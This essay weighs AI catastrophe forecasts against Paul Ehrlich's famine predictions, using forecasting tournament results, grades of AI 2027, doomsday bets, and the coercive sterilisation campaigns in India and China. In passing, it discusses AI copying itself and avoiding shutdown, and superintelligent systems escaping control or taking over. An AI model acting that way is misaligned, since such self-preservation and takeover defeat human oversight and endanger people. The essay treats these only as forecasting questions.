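| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
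| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On average, the specialists had assigned the actual results about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying the four ratios together would overstate the evidence, because the same advances in AI lay behind all four results, making them closer to one independent observation than to four.

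The two groups did equally well over all the questions the institute scored, which included energy and weapons. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, so they had not underrated technology in general. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that assumes nothing will change. The institute found no relationship between people's short-run accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was, so finding the best forecasters would have told a reader almost nothing about which side was right on extinction.

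The superforecasters continued to underestimate AI after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. AI researchers also expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess for when AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but it did so within two years. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. Todd thinks it would have been sensible to assume that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

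Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in this conclusion, but he also graded his own forecasts and found that most of his clear misses had underestimated the pace of progress. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Why do the two camps disagree?

If the camps differed mainly over how fast AI would improve, the results above should be bringing them together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the spring of 2023 by asking 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not to spend eight weeks trying to understand each other. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. The institute reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential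 catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not credit the discussions for their change of mind. *Risk Analysis* later published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

The worried group was not typical of AI specialists, whose median forecast in the tournament was far lower. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that paid for the study and funds work on AI risk, helped choose the group's members. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between their forecasts.

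Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of more than 20. Questions about progress in most AI abilities, and about AI's effect on the economy, mattered even less. So it is unsurprising that fast progress since 2023 has not settled the argument.

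The two groups agreed on more than one would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. For a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including great misery or a much smaller population, the sceptics gave a probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. They disagreed about how soon AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median year was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

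These dates came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. Assuming slow change has worked well on most subjects, as the success of the no-change rule shows, but poorly on AI benchmarks. The worried group's assumption relies on a comparison between species and software that nobody has been able to test.

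The two groups also differed over how far to trust a long chain of reasoning. If a catastrophe needs five things to happen, each with an 80% chance, its overall chance is only 33%, so a sceptic can accept that every step is likely and still expect humanity to survive. But the worried group thought that survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right, in which case the same arithmetic gives humanity a 33% chance of surviving. Multiplying probabilities cannot settle this disagreement, which is about what would happen if nobody did anything special.

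### How is *AI 2027* doing?

Among the pessimists, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) have done the most to make their forecasts testable. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, runs month by month from 2025 and contains dozens of predictions that readers can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They calculated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but struggle to find many users.

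| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
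| China brings its AI laboratories under central control | By mid-2026 | Had not happened by December 2026 |

The authors graded the first three of these themselves. They counted the software test as a clear miss, since AI had made only about a fifth of the gain they expected. The later revenue figure comes from Todd, who ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined, even though its pace was meant to be aggressive.

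Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors have also kept changing their dates. In January 2026 Kokotajlo expected AI to take over programming at the leading companies in late 2029. By April he had moved this to mid-2028 because coding systems were improving faster than he had expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates slightly closer again.

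The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes research 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as a system so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the system.

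The update also records that the forecasters had badly underestimated the speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They also published the update in a hurry, and most of the change depends on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, and the lead over the scenario would probably disappear.

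These authors have moved their forecast dates both earlier and later, whereas critics say that prophets move the date whenever it gets close. They also gave their reasons and published the old figures beside the new ones, which Ehrlich did not do. But someone who revises a forecast every few months can always point to a recent version that looks good. The fairest test is therefore the original scenario of April 2025, which predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on most measures other than revenue.

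### Forecasts of ability and forecasts of disaster

Nearly all the successful forecasts so far have been about what AI would be able to do. A warning of AI catastrophe also depends on a second forecast, that very able systems will escape control and kill or disempower people. Suppose someone gives superintelligent AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 40% chance of killing everyone if it does, for an overall risk of 20%. If it arrives, they were right to take that possibility seriously, and the overall risk rises to 40%, but they don't yet know whether 40% was a sensible estimate.

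Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% when asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Proving the superforecasters wrong about the speed of AI would therefore make them more worried, but most of the disagreement would remain.

There is some evidence about the second kind of forecast, and it is less favorable to the pessimists. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast of the following five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the technical parts held up well. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents. But he was mostly wrong about society. He expected a great surge of AI propaganda, chatbots that changed people's political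 opinions, and an internet divided into separate ideological worlds, but these happened less than he feared or not at all.

In all of those misses, Kokotajlo overestimated harm. Ehrlich was also wrong about the 1970s mainly in the harm he expected, not in his population figures. Five years of propaganda are weak evidence about whether a superintelligent system would kill people, because Kokotajlo expects that harm to come from the system's own aims, not from how people use it. But the fact that both men overestimated harm is a reason not to give Kokotajlo's forecasts of disaster full credit for his success in predicting capabilities.

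The most prominent forecasts of what AI would be able to do have often failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September, of which one came true. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both men also warn of catastrophe. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are too few to outweigh the larger comparisons, which found that most people expected slower progress than occurred. But they do show that being alarmed about AI has not made people reliable at predicting dates.

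### How long should a prophet have?

Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, studied under Ehrlich at Stanford but later came to doubt him. In a 2015 documentary, he asked how many years must pass without the world ending before someone concludes that their reason for expecting it to end was wrong.

How much quiet years should count against a theory of disaster depends on how soon it predicted the disaster. Suppose someone has 50% confidence in a theory that implies a 20% chance of disaster every year, and otherwise expects no disaster. Their confidence should fall to 44% after one quiet year, 25% after five, and just under 10% after ten. If the theory implied only a 1% chance each year, their confidence would still be 38% after fifty quiet years. Ehrlich named a decade and described what would happen in it, so he could have answered Brand by 1980, or by 1990 going by his revised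 edition.

Conditional warnings are harder to test. If someone expects disaster only after superintelligent AI arrives, the years before then don't test the warning, and the wait could last indefinitely. They can still commit themselves by saying when they expect such AI. The blogger who searched for false alarms wrote that if no AI able to disempower humanity has appeared within ten years, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf. That deadline falls in early 2035. Hinton said in 2023 that AI would surpass people within five to 20 years, so his latest date is 2043.

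### Betting on the end of the world

Betting money can make forecasters give more exact answers. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan explains that the optimist pays first so that the pessimist has extra money to spend before the world ends, if it does. Caplan (2017) announced his bet with Yudkowsky that January. Caplan pays $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky pays $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if the world has not ended.

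The terms imply a probability. Let p be the chance that AI ends the world before 2030, and r the yearly return, after inflation, that the pessimist could get or would have to pay elsewhere. The pessimist breaks even when the money received equals the present value of the expected repayment:

100 = 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)^13

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
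| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About zero |

At a rate of 2%, Yudkowsky gains on average if the true chance of catastrophe by 2030 is above 35%, and Caplan gains if it is below. The bet therefore doesn't separate people who fear AI from people who don't. Alexander's odds of one in five to one in three have no deadline, so his figure for 2030 must be lower, and he ought to prefer Caplan's side. A pessimist who put the chance at 20% could take Yudkowsky's side without expecting a loss only if the repayment were at most about $162.

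Shorter bets reveal more about what people believe because interest matters less. In 2024 an optimist paid €10,000 to a campaign for a pause in AI development. In return, a supporter of the campaign promised to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if the optimist or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. At 2% interest, the supporter breaks even only if the chance of doom within those four years is about 46%. He may also have wanted the campaign to have the money sooner, but terms like these are hard to explain unless he had a very strong fear of AI.

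In a bet on the end of the world, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to pay, and someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save. Only Caplan could gain in reputation from winning, because nobody would be alive to credit Yudkowsky. The terms also cover only part of what people fear. Under the 2017 agreement, the world has not ended if "biological humans" are still living on its surface on 1 January 2030, so Yudkowsky would owe Caplan $200 even if AI had taken permanent control of the planet and left some people alive.

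## What harm came from acting on the famine forecasts, and what does that imply for AI policy?

A government that acts on a false forecast can permanently harm people who never heard of the forecast. In the 1960s and 1970s, American writers proposed leaving whole countries to starve, and the governments of India and China forced millions of people to undergo operations. Some critics of AI catastrophe warnings treat this history as a reason not to restrict AI. The history supports their argument only if the famine forecasts caused much of the harm and if restrictions on AI would resemble what those governments did.

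### Choosing who should starve

In *Famine 1975!* the Paddock brothers proposed that the United States sort hungry countries by triage, an idea from military medicine. Doctors with too many casualties treat the people whom prompt care can save, and leave those who will die or recover anyway. The Paddocks thought Libya could buy food with its oil money and needed no help. They thought Pakistan, or at least its western half, might become self-sufficient if American grain kept it going. India, in their view, was probably beyond saving, so it should get no more food.

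Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that there was "no rational choice" except to adopt some form of this plan. His version sorted regions as well as countries, so some parts of India might receive aid but not others, and West Pakistan might receive it but not East Pakistan. Governments would have to control migration so that people from areas without aid could not overwhelm the areas receiving it.

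The American government never adopted the plan, although President Johnson did hold back grain to put pressure on India. In 1967, the year the Paddocks published their book, India imported enough grain, most of it American, to feed some 50 million people for a year. Indian farmers harvested a record wheat crop the following spring. If Johnson had followed the Paddocks' advice, the forecast of an unavoidable famine in India might have caused one. The idea behind the plan was still current in 1975, when Alan Berg of the World Bank drafted a reply to it, *Fear of Trying* (Berg 1975).

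### India's programme before 1975

Indian officials were worried about population growth before Ehrlich wrote about it. Prakash traces the concern to Indian economists of the 1930s in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, an extract from his history of the period. In 1940 a planning committee chaired by Jawaharlal Nehru, later the first prime minister, endorsed population control and warned in its report that "inferior social strata" were having more children than the upper castes. The Ford Foundation made its first large grant to India's programme in 1959. American leaders were also worried by then. The historian Matthew Connelly opens *Seeing Beyond the State* with a December 1958 meeting of President Eisenhower's National Security Council on foreign aid and population.

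In 1966 India began paying its states 30 rupees for each vasectomy and 40 for each woman sterilised, and the states could pass some of this money on to patients. Prakash found that poor people came forward in the greatest numbers when they were hungry. In Bihar about 100,000 people accepted sterilisation or an intrauterine device during the drought of 1966–67, and 200,000 the year after. In 1967 the new health minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, proposed compulsory sterilisation for fathers of large families, but the cabinet rejected the proposal.

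Foreign donors encouraged this approach. Connelly's *Controlling Passions* describes a study by the economist Stephen Enke that purported to show that paying poor people to accept sterilisation or an intrauterine device did 250 times as much for development as other aid. Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, said in 1969 that the bank would not finance health care unless it was closely tied to population control, because clinics usually lowered the death rate. Staff in programmes judged by the number of devices fitted also worked carelessly. In a 1971 study in the state of Maharashtra, 58% of women reported pain after the procedure and 43% reported severe bleeding.

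### The Emergency

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, censored the press and jailed more than 100,000 opponents. Her son Sanjay took charge of population control. According to Connelly's longer history, quoted in Econlib (2008), officials made sterilisation a condition for irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, medical care and promotions, and gave quotas even to policemen and train conductors. Families who lost their homes in slum clearances could not build new ones elsewhere unless they consented to sterilisation. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports that the drive mainly affected the poor and the lower castes.

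India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) gives the figures that a commission of inquiry collected afterwards.

| Sterilisations, April 1976 to March 1977 | Government target | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

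The national total was more than three times the previous year's 2.6 million. Nobody knows how many of the people sterilised would have chosen the operation freely. The commission also received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people. *Male sterilization and violence*, a study of the drive's later effects, gives a slightly higher total of 8.3 million operations, of which 6.2 million were vasectomies.

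Foreign donors knew about the abuses. Connelly quotes a Swedish official who acknowledged that too many stories of young, unmarried men being dragged to the camps were true and recommended "civilized and gentle pressure" instead. McNamara flew to Delhi to show his support. The World Bank, Sweden and the International Planned Parenthood Federation decided to give more money. The Indian news report *Muslim village remembers horror of Emergency-era forced sterilisation* (Madhyamam) puts the World Bank's contribution at $66 million.

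Gandhi eventually curbed the campaign, but too late to save her government. When she called an election in 1977, her party lost 141 of the 142 seats in the states where sterilisations had risen most. Some of the damage may have lasted. *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) examines why most Indian households pay for private care, often from people with no medical qualifications, when public doctors are nearly free. Sanjay Gandhi's influence was strongest near the capital, so Sur used each state's distance from Delhi to separate the effect of the drive from other causes. He estimates that the average increase in sterilisations lowered the share of households using public health care four decades later by about 19 percentage points, compared with an average share of 44%. Sur found that distance from Delhi did not track income or population growth before 1976. But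 India has only a few dozen states, and the north and south differ in many ways, so the true effect could be much smaller.

### China's one-child policy

China began forcing people to limit their families well before it announced the one-child policy in 1980. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes a campaign from the early 1970s that allowed two children in cities and three in the countryside. Local officials recorded women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unapproved pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman to about 2.8 by the end of the decade. That drop accounted for at least 70% of the total decline up to the 2010s.

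The case for going further came partly from Song Jian, a missile scientist. In 1978 he attended a congress in Helsinki on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. The anthropologist Greenhalgh (2003) argues that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, above all from the Club of Rome, the international group behind *The Limits to Growth*. Song adapted the group's methods to calculate that China should aim for a population of 700 million or less in a century, which would require about one child per woman. *Missile Science, Population Science* (Greenhalgh 2005) credits him with persuading China's leaders that there was no other way.

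Whyte and colleagues give more weight to politics. The leaders wanted income per person to grow faster and were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, before Song had produced his projections. Both accounts can be true if the leaders wanted stricter limits and Song's equations made the strictest one seem scientifically necessary.

In 1983 alone, China performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, yet fertility only fluctuated for most of the 1980s. Chinese officials later claimed that the one-child policy had prevented 400 million births. They derived that figure from a study that covered the years from 1970 and assumed that China's birth rate would barely have fallen without state campaigns. In 16 countries with similar starting birth rates that did not force people to limit births, the rate fell from about 36 per thousand in 1970 to 22 in 1998. Whyte and colleagues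 conclude that a two-child limit would have worked about as well with far less suffering.

### How far was Ehrlich responsible?

Hostile obituaries blamed Ehrlich for both countries' policies. The Washington Examiner called them "the fruits of his labor", and Breakthrough Journal said he had inspired the one-child policy. There is little evidence that he influenced China's policy. An essay in Law & Liberty says that Song picked up *The Population Bomb* in Helsinki along with *The Limits to Growth*, but Greenhalgh mentions only the Club of Rome in summaries of her research. Even if Song read Ehrlich, China had by then been enforcing birth limits for most of a decade.

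India's sterilisation payments, targets and first proposal for compulsion all came before Ehrlich's book. *Storming the Citadels of Poverty* (2014), which draws on the commission's archive, argues that officials saw sterilisation as a technical solution to poverty. Preventing the famine that Ehrlich predicted was not the government's main aim. The harm therefore came much more from the wider Malthusian argument than from any forecast of famine in the 1970s.

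Ehrlich had more influence on donors. Connelly says money began pouring in after the book, and in 1969 Congress raised the American aid agency's family-planning budget to $50 million, 20 times its level three years earlier. Much of that increase must have come before the book had many readers, but Congress doubled the budget two years later, when Ehrlich was famous. Even *Paul Ehrlich, False Prophet*, another hostile obituary, published in First Things, says he "more caught the wave of alarmism than created it", which seems about right.

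Ehrlich is more clearly responsible for what he recommended. He wrote that when Chandrasekhar suggested sterilising all Indian men with three or more children, the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, and should have supplied helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors. He called this "coercion in a good cause". Smithsonian magazine says that he did not advocate the brutality of the later programmes, but no government could have sterilised millions of unwilling men without brutality. Ehrlich told the magazine that the book's main contribution was to make population control "acceptable" as a topic of debate. If he was right, he also helped to make coercion respectable, since he defended both in the same book. There is no direct evidence that his defence of coercion swayed McNamara or the Swedish officials in 1976, but it would have made their decision easier to defend.

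### From population control to AI

Vox's *The man who bet against humanity — and lost* (2026), an essay on Ehrlich's death, draws the lesson that predictions of doom are seductive and dangerous. McKenzie had already applied that lesson to AI in Pessimists Archive, citing forced sterilisation and the medicines that a pause in AI development would delay. These examples support two separate objections, that fear leads people to accept cruelty and that caution harms people even when nobody is cruel.

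The comparison with sterilisation is weak for most proposed AI policies. A labourer in Haryana who refused a vasectomy could lose his ration card. A company that must test a model for another six months loses revenue, and it can hire lawyers and lobby politicians. The comparison is stronger for a worldwide ban, which Yudkowsky wanted governments to enforce by bombing data centres if necessary. A government that believed everyone would otherwise die might accept a great many deaths to enforce it.

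Connelly blames the abuses on planners who set out to save humanity while refusing "to be accountable to any humans in particular". That criticism could apply equally to an AI regulator with emergency powers and to a company whose managers decide how much risk everyone else must bear. Indian voters removed the government behind the sterilisation drive within two years of the declaration of emergency. China's people had no such vote, and the one-child limit lasted until the end of 2015.

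People who warn about AI can also reply that a harmful response to a danger does not prove the danger was unreal. Fear of overpopulation helped to spread Norman Borlaug's wheat as well as forced sterilisation. A review on History News Network similarly argues that the leaders of family planning made grievous mistakes and were silent about coercion for too long, but learned from this and now save many lives. Sterilisation could not have prevented the famine Ehrlich expected, even if he had been right about the danger. He expected mass starvation within ten years, yet wrote that "even drastic population control measures need decades to work". A proposal to slow AI also needs to show how the delay would reduce the danger in time.

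Ignoring a warning can kill people too. Public health experts warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, and most governments allowed it for another half century. In Bihar, officials were slow to admit how serious the drought was, and relief came later than it should have. Counting only the harm from false alarms, or only the disasters that followed ignored warnings, would be misleading.

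### Comparing the two errors

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody slows down, r the share of that risk which a delay would remove, L the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and D the number who would die because of the delay. Counting only deaths, the delay is worth having if

p × r × L > D

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people alive. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually lead to medicines that prevent 5% of those deaths, postponing everything by one year means three million more deaths. If it will prevent half of them, the delay means 30 million more. These percentages are invented, and so are the values of r in the table. The table gives the chance of catastrophe above which a one-year delay prevents more deaths than it causes.

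| Share of the risk that the delay removes | AI would prevent 5% of deaths | AI would prevent 50% of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 36% |

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists' median chance of extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If a one-year delay removed 10% of that risk, and AI would have prevented 5% of deaths during that year, the specialists should want the delay and the superforecasters should be almost indifferent. If the delay removed only 1% of the risk, neither group should want it. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a pause because they differ over what researchers would achieve in the extra year. If a pause only let a less careful company or country take the lead, it would increase the risk, and no level of danger would justify it.

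McKenzie's argument about medicines is therefore a good reason to include D, but he gives no figure for p and only asserts that a pause "won't save humanity from doom". He also counts all of AI's benefits as lost during a pause, although governments could exempt systems built for medical research, and new drugs would need years of trials even without a pause.

Ehrlich made the opposite mistake and treated D as zero. Near the end of *The Population Bomb* he offered a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is safe because a believer loses nothing if God does not exist. Ehrlich wrote that if he was wrong about famine, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. But thirty pages earlier he had recommended compulsory sterilisation and the withdrawal of food aid, which could harm people even if his forecast was wrong.

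It also matters whether people can undo each error. Nobody can reverse an extinction. A government can end a pause, though it can't bring back people who died waiting for a drug. That favours delay when the estimated harms are close, provided the delay ends. China kept its limit on births for decades after fertility had fallen, which is a reason to write an expiry date into any restriction on AI. Officials can also mislead people about what is reversible. Sur cites a survey from the time that found Indian health workers quietly told hesitant people that doctors could undo a sterilisation later.

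The formula becomes dangerous when L, the number of lives at stake, is very large. Removing a tenth of a one-in-100,000 chance of human extinction would save 8,300 expected lives. By that calculation, a programme as deadly as India's sterilisation drive would be justified if it reduced the risk by that much. Ehrlich reasoned this way when he admitted that his plans sounded callous and told readers to "remember the alternative". Governments can guard against such reasoning by ruling out some remedies regardless of their expected benefit, and by requiring stronger evidence before taking irreversible action. India's cabinet observed such a limit in 1967, when it rejected Chandrasekhar's proposal. Nine years later, with the opposition in jail and the press censored, the government abandoned that limit.
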